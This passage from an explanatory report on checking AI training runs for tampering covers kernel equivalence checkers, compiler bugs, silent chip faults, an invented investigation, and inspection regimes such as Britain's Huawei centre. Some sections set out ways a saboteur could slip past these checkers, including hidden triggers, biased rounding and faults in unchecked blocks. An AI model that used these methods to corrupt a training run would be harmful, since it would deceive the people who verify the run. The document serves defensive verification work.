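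Agents can also write proofs. A separate program checks each step, so an agent's mistake can't make a false proof pass. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes ProofWright, a system that uses a language model to write proofs that PyTorch and CUDA code are equivalent. The paper reports that ProofWright so far handles only some of the simplest tasks in KernelBench, the collection of kernel-writing tasks described earlier.

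### Proving that two kernels are equivalent

An *equivalence checker* is a tool that tries to prove that two programs compute the same function. An inspector can write a slow, simple kernel, read it in full, and use an equivalence checker to compare it with the fast kernel that the training job uses. Driscoll and colleagues built such a checker, called Volta, which shares its name with an older generation of NVIDIA chips. It takes the PTX of both kernels, along with the sizes and memory locations of their inputs and outputs. It accepts kernels written by a person, a compiler or a language model.

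A kernel runs as many threads grouped into blocks, and threads in the same block exchange results through shared memory. Volta simulates one block with symbols in place of numbers, so each output becomes a formula in the inputs. It runs one thread until that thread has to wait for others, then moves on to the next.

During the simulation, Volta records every use of the block's memory. If one thread writes to a location that another thread uses, and neither waits for the other, the result can depend on which thread is faster. This error is called a *data race*, and Volta rejects any kernel that contains one. It also rejects kernels whose threads would wait for one another forever. Driscoll and colleagues proved that, without these errors, every possible timing of the threads leads to the same formulas, so simulating one timing is enough.

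Attention provides an example. It turns scores x₁ to x₄ into weights

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃) + exp(x₄))

A simple kernel computes this directly. FlashAttention instead reads the scores one at a time and keeps a running maximum m and a running total d. When a new score v arrives, it computes

m′ = max(m, v) and d′ = d × exp(m − m′) + exp(v − m′)

The first term adjusts the old total to the new maximum. After the last score, d is the sum of exp(xⱼ − M) over all the scores, where M is the overall maximum. The kernel then returns exp(xᵢ − M)/d. The factor exp(−M) cancels from the top and bottom of this fraction, which leaves the simple formula.

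Volta has to recognise such equalities automatically. For ordinary polynomials, it is enough to subtract one from the other, multiply everything out, and check that every coefficient is zero. Driscoll and colleagues proved that a similar test works with exponentials. If

p₁(x)exp(h₁(x)) + … + pₖ(x)exp(hₖ(x)) = 0 for every x

and the exponents h₁ to hₖ are all different polynomials without constant terms, then the polynomials p₁ to pₖ must all be zero. With a single variable, this is because one exponential eventually outgrows all the others, so they can't cancel it.

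The method is *sound*, meaning that if it finds two kernels equivalent, they give equal results for all real-number inputs. It is also *complete*, meaning that if it finds them different, some input makes their results differ. Both guarantees apply only to kernels whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on the data, and completeness also requires formulas that the theorem covers. Driscoll and colleagues used a proof assistant to check the central proof about thread timing, but users still have to trust the Volta program itself.

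### Which kernels Volta verified

The table gives the time for simulating both kernels and comparing their formulas, on one core of a server processor.

| Optimised kernels | Number verified | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, from an NVIDIA tutorial | 3 | under 0.01 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication, from Boehm's tutorial | 6 | 121 to 129 seconds |
| FlashAttention and FlashAttention-2 | 3 | 158 to 163 seconds |
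| Convolution written by a language model | 1 | 46 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication written by Claude Code | 3 | 42 to 53 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication from the TileLang compiler | 3 | 4 to 79 seconds |

Volta also rejected the last three versions of the code in NVIDIA's tutorial on sums because they contained data races. Those versions relied on groups of threads running in step, which newer chips don't guarantee. Volta also checked five kernels from public projects, where it detected the known races in the code from before the developers' fixes and found none in the fixed code.

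A data-dependent trigger would have difficulty getting past Volta. If the trigger uses a branch, Volta does not analyse the kernel, and if it uses arithmetic instead, the output formula changes and the proof fails.

Driscoll and colleagues assumed that all blocks behave alike and compared only the first block of each kernel. This is reasonable when looking for accidental errors, but an attacker could write a kernel that behaves correctly in the first block and wrongly in another. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 64 × 64 tiles takes 4,096 blocks. At about 128 seconds per block, checking them all would take six days on one core, or a little over an hour on the test machine's 128 cores if it had enough memory. Each matrix size also needs its own proof.

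The tests also covered only part of a training step. They included no attention kernel for the backward pass. Volta doesn't support square roots, which normalisation layers and the Adam update rule use. It also doesn't support the asynchronous memory transfers that the fastest kernels for recent NVIDIA chips rely on.

If a tampered NVCC compiles both kernels, it could make the same change in each, and Volta would still report them as equivalent. To avoid this, the inspector could compile the simple kernel with Clang or read its PTX, which is only 185 lines long for Boehm's first matrix multiplication.

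### Proving one output at a time

Biberstein and colleagues released a different kind of checker, Dirigo, in September 2026. It compares a PyTorch program with a version in which custom kernels replace some of the operations. The two versions don't have to divide the work into blocks in the same way, as they do for Volta. If A and B are the two programs, x is the input and ℓ is a position in the output, they are equivalent when

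A(x)[ℓ] = B(x)[ℓ] for every x and every ℓ

Dirigo compares two programs at one output position for every possible input x, whereas an ordinary test compares all positions for a single x. It works backwards from that position to the inputs that affect it and builds a formula for each program. It then gives both formulas to Z3, a general-purpose solver, which either finds an input that makes them differ or proves that there is none.

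Dirigo checked 6,988 programs with kernels written by Sakana AI's system, all of which had passed KernelBench's test on random inputs. It found errors in 600 of them, or 8.6%. In 374 cases a kernel broke the rules of GPU programming, for instance by reading outside its memory. In the other 226 the formula was wrong, and Dirigo produced an input for which the two programs gave clearly different results. NVIDIA's error-detection tool flagged only three of these.

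In one faulty program, a kernel should have added up 64 numbers but stopped after 32. The program then applied GELU, a function that returns almost zero for large negative numbers. With the test's random inputs, the full sum and the half sum were both so negative that the final outputs barely changed. Across 400,000 sampled outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, while the test allowed 0.01. An attacker could deliberately make a change that a later operation hides from random tests.

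Dirigo also proved 1,646 programs correct at every output position. For others it checked only some positions, ran out of time, or encountered features it doesn't support. Biberstein and colleagues estimated that 58% of the programs without known errors could be checked completely within an hour on 40 threads, but that some would take up to seven years.

Checking a few positions works well for accidental errors because they usually affect the whole output. Of the 226 wrong formulas, 213 affected every position sampled. But an attacker could alter a single position among millions. Dirigo partly guards against this by finding the different paths that threads can take through a kernel and checking at least one position from each. An attacker might avoid creating a separate path by singling out the position with arithmetic instead of a branch.

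Dirigo has a more serious gap for a checker worried about closed libraries. It examines the custom kernels but treats PyTorch's own operations as correct by definition and ignores the kernels they launch. If PyTorch calls a tampered cuBLAS to multiply matrices, Dirigo won't detect the tampering.

### Proofs about distributed training and compiler rules

Other tools check the software above the kernels. Large models don't fit on one chip, so a training framework divides the matrices among several chips and adds communication steps to combine the partial results. If two chips each compute part of a gradient and the framework leaves out the step that adds the parts, training continues with wrong gradients and no error message. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) searched the histories of three training frameworks and found 79 bugs in this dividing and combining.

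The tool TrainVerify compares two descriptions of a training step. One describes the model as if it ran on a single chip of unlimited size. The other is the execution plan, which lists every operation and communication step on every chip, including the backward pass and the weight update. TrainVerify divides the plan into stages, proves on smaller matrices that each stage matches the single-chip description, and relies on a mathematical argument to extend the result to the full size. It verified plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion weights and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, taking up to half a day for the largest models.

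A tampered framework that left a gradient out of the plan would fail this check. But Lu and colleagues assume that the compilers, kernel libraries and communication software below the framework carry out the plan. They considered it impractical to verify this software too, partly because it often depends on the vendor's closed code.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses another task, proving that implementations of the same model in different frameworks agree. Such a proof could help a checker replaying a laboratory's training steps with independent code, because it could rule out differences between the two descriptions of the model before the replay begins.

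Compilers can also introduce changes when they simplify a model. XLA contains hundreds of rewrite rules that replace a group of operations with a faster equivalent, and its developers have relied on tests rather than proofs to check them. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves such rules correct for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions.

A rule that is correct in one dimension can fail in two. Suppose one program keeps the first half of a list, the other keeps every second element starting with the first, and both then set everything except the first element to zero. Their results are the same. In a table, the corresponding operations set to zero only the entries that are in neither the first row nor the first column, so the two programs can leave different numbers in that row and column. For each rule, TensorRight calculates how many dimensions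 it has to check to guarantee that the result holds for any larger number of dimensions.

Arora and colleagues proved 115 of the 175 rules in the part of XLA they studied, 108 of them in less than a second each. Their tool can't express rules that rearrange an array's layout. The proofs apply to the rules as the researchers wrote them in their own notation, not to XLA's code, so a tampered copy of XLA could contain a different rule, or an extra step that isn't a rule at all.

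### What proofs over real numbers leave out

All four tools model a chip's floating-point numbers as real numbers, which have unlimited precision. They do this because nearly every fast kernel changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding, so a tool that modelled rounding exactly would reject most untampered kernels. Driscoll and colleagues also considered methods that calculate the largest possible rounding error, but found that the limits are too loose to be useful for reordered sums.

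A proof over the reals still rules out many kinds of tampering. A kernel that adds 0.0001 to every result computes a different formula, so the proof fails however small the addition is. The proof also fails if the kernel omits a term or contains a backdoor that replaces an output when its trigger appears.

The proof doesn't rule out a bias that comes from rounding. Volta treats conversions between number formats as if they changed nothing, so a kernel could round its results towards zero instead of to the nearest number, or convert them to a coarser format and back, and still pass. The FlashAttention kernel that made training collapse could also pass, because its flaw disappears in exact arithmetic.

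Rounding towards zero makes BF16 results just above 1 too small by 0.0039 on average, 39 times the shift of 0.0001 in the earlier examples. The largest error is 0.0078, about half of PyTorch's default tolerance. By the earlier formula, the signed average would expose this bias after about nine outputs. A checker who has proved a kernel's formula therefore still needs the signed-average test.

In principle, an attacker could combine a trigger with biased rounding by writing a kernel that rounds normally on most inputs and towards zero only when a pattern appears. Dirigo can represent a data-dependent choice between two values, but it would find nothing wrong because the two values are equal over the reals. A numerical test would also miss the attack unless its inputs contained the pattern. The attacker could change a result only by the size of a rounding error, which limits the damage but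 doesn't rule it out.

Proofs that include rounding would be easier for a library such as RepOps, which fixes the order of every operation. A checker could treat each rounded addition or multiplication as a single step and require both kernels to apply the same steps to the same numbers in the same order. This check would reject ordinary fast kernels, but a library with a fixed order is supposed to pass it.

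### Software below the proof

Each tool leaves the software below the level it examines unchecked.

| Tool | What it compares | What still has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | a model and its plan for many chips | compilers, kernel and communication libraries, driver |
| TensorRight | the two sides of an XLA rewrite rule | XLA's actual code, code generation, ptxas, driver |
| Dirigo | a PyTorch program and a version with custom kernels | libraries behind PyTorch's operations, ptxas, driver |
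| Volta | two kernels in PTX | ptxas, driver |

The chip and the proof tool have to be trusted in every case. Volta works closest to the chip, but it can't detect changes that ptxas makes when translating PTX into machine code, or later edits to that machine code, such as the one early versions of DeepGEMM made for speed.

Volta would also be of limited use for cuBLAS. Chips normally run the library's ready-made machine code, and a clean PTX version is no evidence that the machine code matches it. Where the library includes PTX, the inspector could force the driver to compile that instead, but would then depend on the driver's closed compiler and probably get a slower kernel.

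For ordinary processors, this last step can be proved correct. The C compiler CompCert comes with a proof that the code it produces behaves as its source code specifies. A similar proof for NVIDIA chips would need a precise description of what every machine instruction does. Outsiders have worked out parts of this description, including the arithmetic of the Tensor Core instructions, but they would also have to describe the instructions for memory, branching and synchronisation. NVIDIA could save them most of this work by publishing its own description, without releasing the source code of ptxas or cuBLAS.

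## Telling tampering from bugs and failing chips

The checker has to explain any mismatch a check finds. Compilers and libraries contain many bugs, and chips sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error, so most mismatches will probably have innocent causes.

### Bugs in compilers

A *miscompilation* occurs when a compiler produces code that doesn't do what the source code specifies. Lebar looked for miscompilations in ptxas by *fuzzing*, which means generating random programs, compiling them, and checking whether the compiled versions behave correctly. In May 2026 he had AI agents write and run the fuzzer. Within three days he had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later he had about 80. Some of them probably share a cause, so the number of separate bugs is smaller. Fairly ordinary sequences of instructions triggered many of the failures.

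AMD's compiler yielded bugs at roughly the same rate. Publishing the source code therefore hadn't made it more reliable, only easier to repair.

When Lebar had agents read LLVM's source code instead, they reported a bug every four minutes in the part for AMD chips and almost two per minute in the part for ordinary processors. One of the roughly 30 reports he had examined was serious. LLVM could split an *atomic* write to memory, which other threads must see all at once or not at all, into two separate writes. He roughly estimated that this would corrupt data 1% of the time. Someone who hit such a bug in a training run might easily blame the chip.

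Given these counts, wrong machine code from ptxas is not, on its own, good evidence of tampering. The counts don't measure how often miscompilations affect real training runs, because fuzzers use random programs, while engineers have run the main training kernels many times.

### Wrong results in the release notes

NVIDIA has issued fixes for critical cuBLAS bugs separately from the toolkit since March 2026, according to its *CUDA Toolkit 12.9 Update 1*. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* describes 14 faults that could produce incorrect results, most of them only under narrow conditions. One affects Hopper chips when other work is running on the same GPU, a matrix multiplication adds its result to an existing matrix, and the kernel groups its thread blocks in certain ways. This fault was present from CUDA 12.8 to 13.2, and cuBLAS could select the affected configurations for BF16 and FP8.

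Another fault, present since an update to CUDA 12.6, occurs when cuBLAS splits a long sum into unequal parts. NVIDIA's description fits the missing-terms bug that Yang and colleagues found, but doesn't mention their work.

Four of the 14 faults appear only when other work is running on the GPU. If a checker copies the inputs and reruns the kernel alone, the kernel will give the right answer every time. A failing chip can behave the same way, and so can a tampered kernel that detects when it is being tested.

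Some cuDNN faults have affected gradients directly. NVIDIA's *cuDNN Release Notes* mention possible incorrect results from certain fused convolutions in the backward pass, and its *cuDNN Release 8.x.x* lists a similar problem with a fused weight-gradient operation, but only on Volta chips in machines with Arm processors. Users find some faults before NVIDIA does. In *cudnnSoftmaxForward returns wrong result for small tensors when upgrading to 8.3.0*, the forum user matthieu.darbois reported getting wrong probabilities after the upgrade, seemingly only with a batch of one. NVIDIA fixed the bug in the next version. AMD's *MIOpen Release notes* also list fixes for wrong results.

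### Chips that miscalculate without warning

*Silent data corruption* occurs when a faulty chip produces a wrong result without raising an error message. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100 chips, and Google estimated that it affected the training of Gemini every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures, neither of which could include corruption that nobody noticed.

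*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A detector running inside the company's training jobs identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. At this rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. The true rate may be higher, because the detector checked only a sample of some operations and ignored others.

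Part of the detector compares sums over a matrix product with sums computed directly from the inputs, much as Freivalds' check does. Lei and colleagues located no faults when they summed the BF16 outputs. All the confirmed detections by this method used the chip's FP32 running totals, taken before the kernel rounded its results.

To study what such faults do to a model, Ma and colleagues took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. On the worst machine, the error in the gradient reached 5.1% of the gradient's size. In pretraining, the faulty machines' loss curves looked identical to the healthy machines', but the weights slowly drifted apart. They did so at similar rates on most of the faulty machines, even though some made far more errors than others, so the size of the final difference in weights is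 a poor measure of how large or frequent the original errors were. When the researchers adapted an existing model to a question-answering task, one machine's loss rose sharply near the end, and the resulting model scored zero.

Tests before deployment don't catch every defective chip. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 23 defective GPUs examined by ByteDance's engineers. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year afterwards. Synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Some chips failed only on certain kernels or with numbers in a certain range. One had errors smaller than 0.001, which could pass many tolerance tests.

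Errors that depend on particular inputs are therefore not a reliable sign of a planted trigger. A failing chip can also flip more than one bit. In the faults simulated in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. The position of the errors can be more informative. In one of ByteDance's cases, the wrong entries formed a regular pattern in the output matrix, mostly in groups of four, and Lei and colleagues traced them to a single execution unit on the chip.

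### A compiler bug that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail a compiler fault in a large AI service. The fault affected text generation, not training, but a checker investigating a training run could face the same difficulties.

To generate text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software for Google's TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token, even at the setting that should always choose it, and they added a workaround.

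The engineers later traced this problem to a difference in precision. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but by default XLA may run some operations in FP32, which the TPU handles natively. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most probable token were comparing slightly different numbers. XLA was working as intended, so the engineers rewrote their own code in August 2025 and removed the workaround.

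The workaround had been hiding a second fault. The software used an approximate *top-k* operation, which quickly finds the most probable tokens but may miss some of the less probable ones. A bug in the TPU version of XLA sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and believed it could also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

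Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Two unrelated faults were also degrading responses during the same weeks, so users' complaints didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to the conversations where the errors occurred.

The complaints eventually led to an investigation, but the bug was hard to pin down because its behavior changed with the operations before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. The engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the bug on a TPU and gave correct results on an ordinary processor. They sent it to XLA's developers and switched to an exact top-k operation. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the programmer Mike Hearn noted that the program only printed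 its results, whereas an automated test could have caught a recurrence.

The difference in precision correctly explained the December problem, but there was also a second fault. A checker who finds a plausible cause should therefore remove it and test again without any workarounds.

### Narrowing down a mismatch

Before rerunning anything, the checker should save the operation's inputs and recorded output, the machine code in use, any cached kernels and all settings, because restarting the job can change some of these. The investigation can then proceed in six steps:

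1. Repeat the operation many times on the same chip, with the same machine code and inputs.
2. Run the same machine code on other chips of the same model.
3. Change the version of the library, compiler or driver, one at a time.
4. Run independent code on the same inputs.
5. Reduce the inputs and the program to the smallest example that still fails.
6. Compare the machine code with a trusted copy or a fresh build.

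| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| errors come and go on one chip only | failing chip | different software or workload on that machine |
| errors come and go on many chips | bug that depends on timing | tampering that acts only occasionally |
| same wrong bits on every chip of the model | software fault | that chip model's normal rounding |
| error disappears in another version | fault in one version | harmless change in the order of additions |
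| independent code supports the laboratory's result | mistake in the checker's replay | component shared by both, such as ptxas |
| error depends on matrix size | ordinary bug | planted fault that imitates one |
| error needs a long, specific pattern of numbers | tampering | chip fault that those numbers happen to trigger |
| machine code differs from the trusted copy | replaced file | old cached kernel or unrecorded build |
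| machine code matches the trusted copy | fault in the supplier's version | change made in memory after loading |

The first two steps work only if the computation is deterministic. The job's layout should also stay the same. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, moving a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss by more than a defective GPU did.

Repeating a training segment can help tell a failing chip from a bug. ByteDance's engineers restarted one job ten times from the same saved state. The loss spiked in at least six of the runs, at varying steps, whereas a bug would normally cause a spike at the same step each time. The engineers took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that one contained a defective GPU.

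The hardest result to interpret is a recorded error that never recurs. If a faulty chip produces an error with probability p on each repeat, the checker needs about 3/p repeats for a 95% chance of seeing another one. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and only one run diverged. At that rate, the checker would need about 150 repeats. The rarest faults that Zheng and colleagues measured appeared once in 100 million replays, which would require about 300 million repeats. A series of repeats without an error therefore doesn't rule out the chip as the cause. It doesn't rule out the library either, because the error may have depended on other work on the GPU.

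To narrow down the cause of mismatches, the checker can look at where they have occurred across the cluster. If they keep occurring on one chip, whatever job it runs, the chip is probably failing. For example, *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) reports occasional loss spikes that all came from a single faulty GPU. If the mismatches are spread over many chips but always involve the same kernel, the cause is more likely to be software.

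The checker should start with light measurements, such as hashes of each operation's output, because heavy measuring code can reduce the errors being investigated. When Zheng and colleagues added such code, two defective GPUs made fewer errors. Measurement can also uncover faults that nobody was looking for. One alarm from ByteDance's detector for faulty chips came from a bug in the training framework that made a kernel write outside its own memory.

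### An invented example

In this invented case, a checker replays sampled steps from a laboratory's training run. The checker uses the same chip model and software versions that the laboratory declared, and requires the results to match bit for bit. All replays up to step 28,400 match, but the replay of step 31,250 does not.

Hashes of the individual operations point to one Triton kernel, which multiplies matrices in the backward pass. About half of its BF16 results are one representable value closer to zero than the checker's. These errors are all within PyTorch's default tolerance.

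The checker now follows the six steps:

1. On the chip that ran step 31,250, 500 repeats all give the same wrong bits.
2. Ten other chips in the laboratory also give these bits. A failing chip is now very unlikely. Since the checker's chips are the same model, the software at the two sites must differ, although the lists of versions match.
3. When the laboratory compiles the kernel afresh with the declared versions of Triton and ptxas, it gives the checker's result. Neighbouring versions do too.
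4. A simulation of the chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor also gives the checker's result.
5. In the smallest failing example, the exact answer is about 1.006. The nearest BF16 number is 1.0078, but the laboratory's kernel returns 1, so it is rounding towards zero.
6. The machine code in the laboratory's cache differs from the fresh build in a single instruction, which converts the results to BF16.

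An earlier version of ptxas could have caused all of this by choosing the wrong rounding, if the cache kept the result. To test this, the checker compiles the same PTX with every version of ptxas from the past two years. None of them produces the cached file, so someone probably edited or replaced it, or built it with a tool missing from the records.

The altered kernel affects every step after it arrives, so the checker can find the first bad step by repeatedly halving the interval. With 2,850 possible steps, this takes at most 12 replays. The first bad step is 30,117, just after maintenance. During that maintenance, somebody used an account shared by 11 engineers to copy a new cache onto the cluster. One of the engineers says he changed the rounding to see whether the kernel would run faster and forgot to change it back.

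### Why intent may remain unproven

The engineer in this example may be telling the truth. DeepSeek's engineers edited machine code for speed, as described earlier, and a forgotten experiment would leave behind the same file as sabotage would.

An attacker can also make a planted fault look like a common mistake, such as a wrong rounding mode, a missing remainder case or a missing wait between threads. Real bugs of these kinds often have narrow triggers, survive for several versions and disappear under test, so none of these features proves intent. An attacker might not need to write new code if a library version with a known fault serves the purpose. They can keep that version in use and plausibly claim to have postponed an update, and its files will have valid signatures and hashes that match the vendor's.

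Tampering is also hard to tell from innocent faults because it is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that innocent faults cause 1,000 mismatches for every one caused by tampering, and that a certain clue is 50 times as common in mismatches caused by tampering as in innocent ones. Among mismatches with that clue, innocent ones would still outnumber those caused by tampering by 20 to 1. The checker would need several independent clues, or one that innocent faults almost never produce.

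Code whose only use is to conceal or select is a clue of the second kind. A bug might omit the last eight terms of a sum, but it would not test the input for a 300-bit pattern like the one in the image experiments by Clifford and colleagues. A kernel that behaves differently when it detects a profiler would also be hard to explain innocently.

Most other evidence of intent is outside the software, in access logs, messages and records of who approved a change. If the fault is in NVIDIA's official version of a closed library, those records belong to NVIDIA, and a checker may never see them.

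### Responding before the cause is known

The response to a confirmed mismatch can begin while the investigation continues, because the first measures are much the same for a bug, a failing chip and sabotage:

1. Quarantine the suspect chip and software, and preserve them as evidence.
2. Return to the last *verified checkpoint*, a saved training state that the checker has good reason to believe the fault didn't affect.
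3. Replay forward from there with the suspect component replaced.

Operators should quarantine suspect hardware before trying any repair, including a restart. Lei and colleagues describe a faulty GPU that passed every offline test after a restart, but the fault returned a month later. A restart also erases anything held only in memory, including any tampering there.

The latest checkpoint may already contain the damage, even if the loss looks normal. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how faults spread by flipping bits during the training of two small language models. Errors in the numbers from which attention computes its scores barely moved the loss at first, but they left some of the largest differences at the end of training. A checkpoint therefore has to be verified by replays rather than by its loss curve.

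In the invented example, the laboratory could return to a checkpoint saved at step 30,100. If it had stopped at step 31,250, it would have to repeat 1,150 steps. Recovering from an intermittent fault would take more work, because the halving method fails when correct steps can follow bad ones. The laboratory would then have to go back to a point before the suspect chip or file was added to the job, or check every step since.

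A smaller correction is enough for some chip faults. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, recomputed only the latest step whenever a detector flagged a suspicious weight update. This limited the damage from simulated faults in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. However, the detector must catch the fault quickly, and recomputing a step with a tampered library may repeat the error.

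ByteDance already separates recovery from diagnosis. Its system first identifies the group of machines where the results diverge, removes that group and resumes training within an hour. Engineers then find and confirm the defective GPU offline. Anthropic was similarly cautious with the top-k bug and withdrew the change from Sonnet 4 even though its engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model.

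## Organising the check among states that distrust one another

When a laboratory checks its own training run, nearly everyone involved wants to find any fault. In a project run by several states, one member may want to hide a fault and another may want to invent one. The technical checks stay the same, but the members also have to agree on who carries them out, with whose code and in whose building.

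The software's vendor is usually subject to one member's laws. NVIDIA is an American company, so the other members have to consider that the US government might order a change to cuBLAS or ptxas and forbid the company to mention it. NVIDIA's source code would help them check, but it is valuable to competitors, some of which may be based in member states. Anyone who reads the code closely enough to find a backdoor will also find ordinary security holes, and an inspector who works for a government may prefer to exploit such a hole than report it.

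Britain faced all of these problems when it inspected the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and it published much of what happened.

### The Huawei inspection centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget. Its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year.

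In 2018 the centre moved into a building that British security teams judged secure enough for the inspectors' work and that Huawei's headquarters accredited to hold all of the company's source code. The inspectors therefore had the code on their own premises, and they had the time and equipment to build it and test the results.

An oversight board supervised the centre from 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The board unanimously agreed its 2019 report, so Huawei's representative accepted the report's severe criticism.

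### Matching the source code to the product

An inspector learns little about a product from reading source code unless the product was built from that code. The British therefore wanted *binary equivalence*, meaning that the centre could use Huawei's source code to build a program equivalent to the one Huawei shipped. The two files could differ, as long as the inspectors could explain any differences.

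The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only a subset of the source code (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply all of it, and finished doing so a year later. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2018), so the inspectors had been reading incomplete code for years. Yet the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) had described the risks to national security as "sufficiently mitigated", whereas in 2018 the board offered only "limited assurance".

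Even with the full code, the builds did not match. Huawei and the centre chose four products for a pilot, and by early 2018 they could rebuild only one repeatably. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

The inspectors traced the trouble to the way Huawei built its software. Build machines still contained files from earlier builds. Some compilers produced different output each time, or changed their optimisations according to an environment variable. Components with the same version number had significantly different contents. By 2019 the centre and the NCSC thought it would be better to redesign the build process from scratch than to keep trying to match individual products.

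The centre verified eight product builds in 2019, eight years after its first attempt. The board still called this a "bespoke project" because Huawei's normal build process did not produce matching files. In 2020 Huawei again supplied eight builds that met the requirement, possibly the same eight, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei also committed to binary equivalence for all officially released carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020.

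Huawei made the work harder by supplying many versions. In 2019, four British operators were using five versions of its 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. A joint training project can avoid this by choosing one version of each library for all members and changing it rarely.

The board warned that a match between source and product does not measure the code's quality or security. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018. One version of a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, in four different versions. In places, the code redefined the name of a safe memory-copying function so that it called an unsafe one. Anyone reading only the lines that used the function would have thought they were safe.

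The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. But in code this poor, as in a kernel library, sabotage would be hard to prove because a deliberate flaw could pass for a mistake.

### Who learns of a weakness first

From 2012 the centre reported each issue to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a weakness was serious enough to affect the whole country, it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that British operators could protect themselves first. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that this happened in 2019. Part of an intelligence agency therefore knew the details of a serious weakness in a foreign company's equipment before the company did. Even so defensive a delay would have given any other country with the same equipment reason to worry. In a joint project, the members should agree in advance when an inspector must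 tell the vendor and all the other members.

Information also leaked the other way, to Huawei, which in 2019 received three reports before the NCSC or the operators did. The reports concerned low-impact issues, and the centre changed its software so that nobody could produce a report for Huawei until the report for the other recipients existed.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei every year, using staff with security clearance. It found that six of the nine hardware deliveries the centre requested from Huawei in 2020 were late, though the board saw no effect on the centre's work. The auditors did not examine the inspectors' technical skill or how access to the building and its computers was controlled. Members of a joint project would want an audit to cover both, since an intruder in the inspectors' computers could falsify their results.

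In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products to inspect. The HCSEC Oversight Board objected that the NCSC had to be entirely free to choose, legally and in practice. The same concern applies to choosing which kernels and training steps to inspect, because a vendor who can influence the selection can steer inspectors away from the tampered ones.

A third government, the United States, also disrupted the work when it placed Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, restricting trade with the company. The restrictions covered the centre because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, and they delayed some of the tools and equipment it needed. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre to a new company that was not on the list. Huawei had meanwhile begun replacing American components, which gave the inspectors new hardware to examine. A member of a joint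 AI project could likewise delay a check through its export rules, deliberately or not. The inspectors should therefore obtain licences, tools and spare chips before training starts.

Less information was made public after 2021. According to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, a later report remained unpublished for nearly two years while the centre continued to work. States that depend on an inspection should receive its findings directly, not wait for the host government to publish them.

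### Viewing source code without keeping it

Microsoft has offered a more limited form of access since 2003, letting approved governments examine source code for Windows and other products. Since 2014 it has opened viewing centres on several continents, including one in Beijing. Visitors study the code on Microsoft-controlled computers and cannot take copies away.

This costs much less than running a permanent inspection centre, and it protects Microsoft's secrets better. But visitors have less time and freedom than the inspectors in Banbury had. They also have to trust that Microsoft showed them the right code, unless they can build it and compare the result with the product they use at home. Huawei's incomplete deliveries show that this problem can last for years even when the inspectors hold the code.

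For a kernel library, NVIDIA could still use a viewing centre to explain a specific mismatch, such as an unexpected order of addition. Inspectors could then test the explanation on their own chips.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

China and NVIDIA had no agreed inspection procedure when a dispute arose in 2025 over the security of the H20, an AI chip that NVIDIA sold in China. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the chip. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for explanations and "relevant proof materials".

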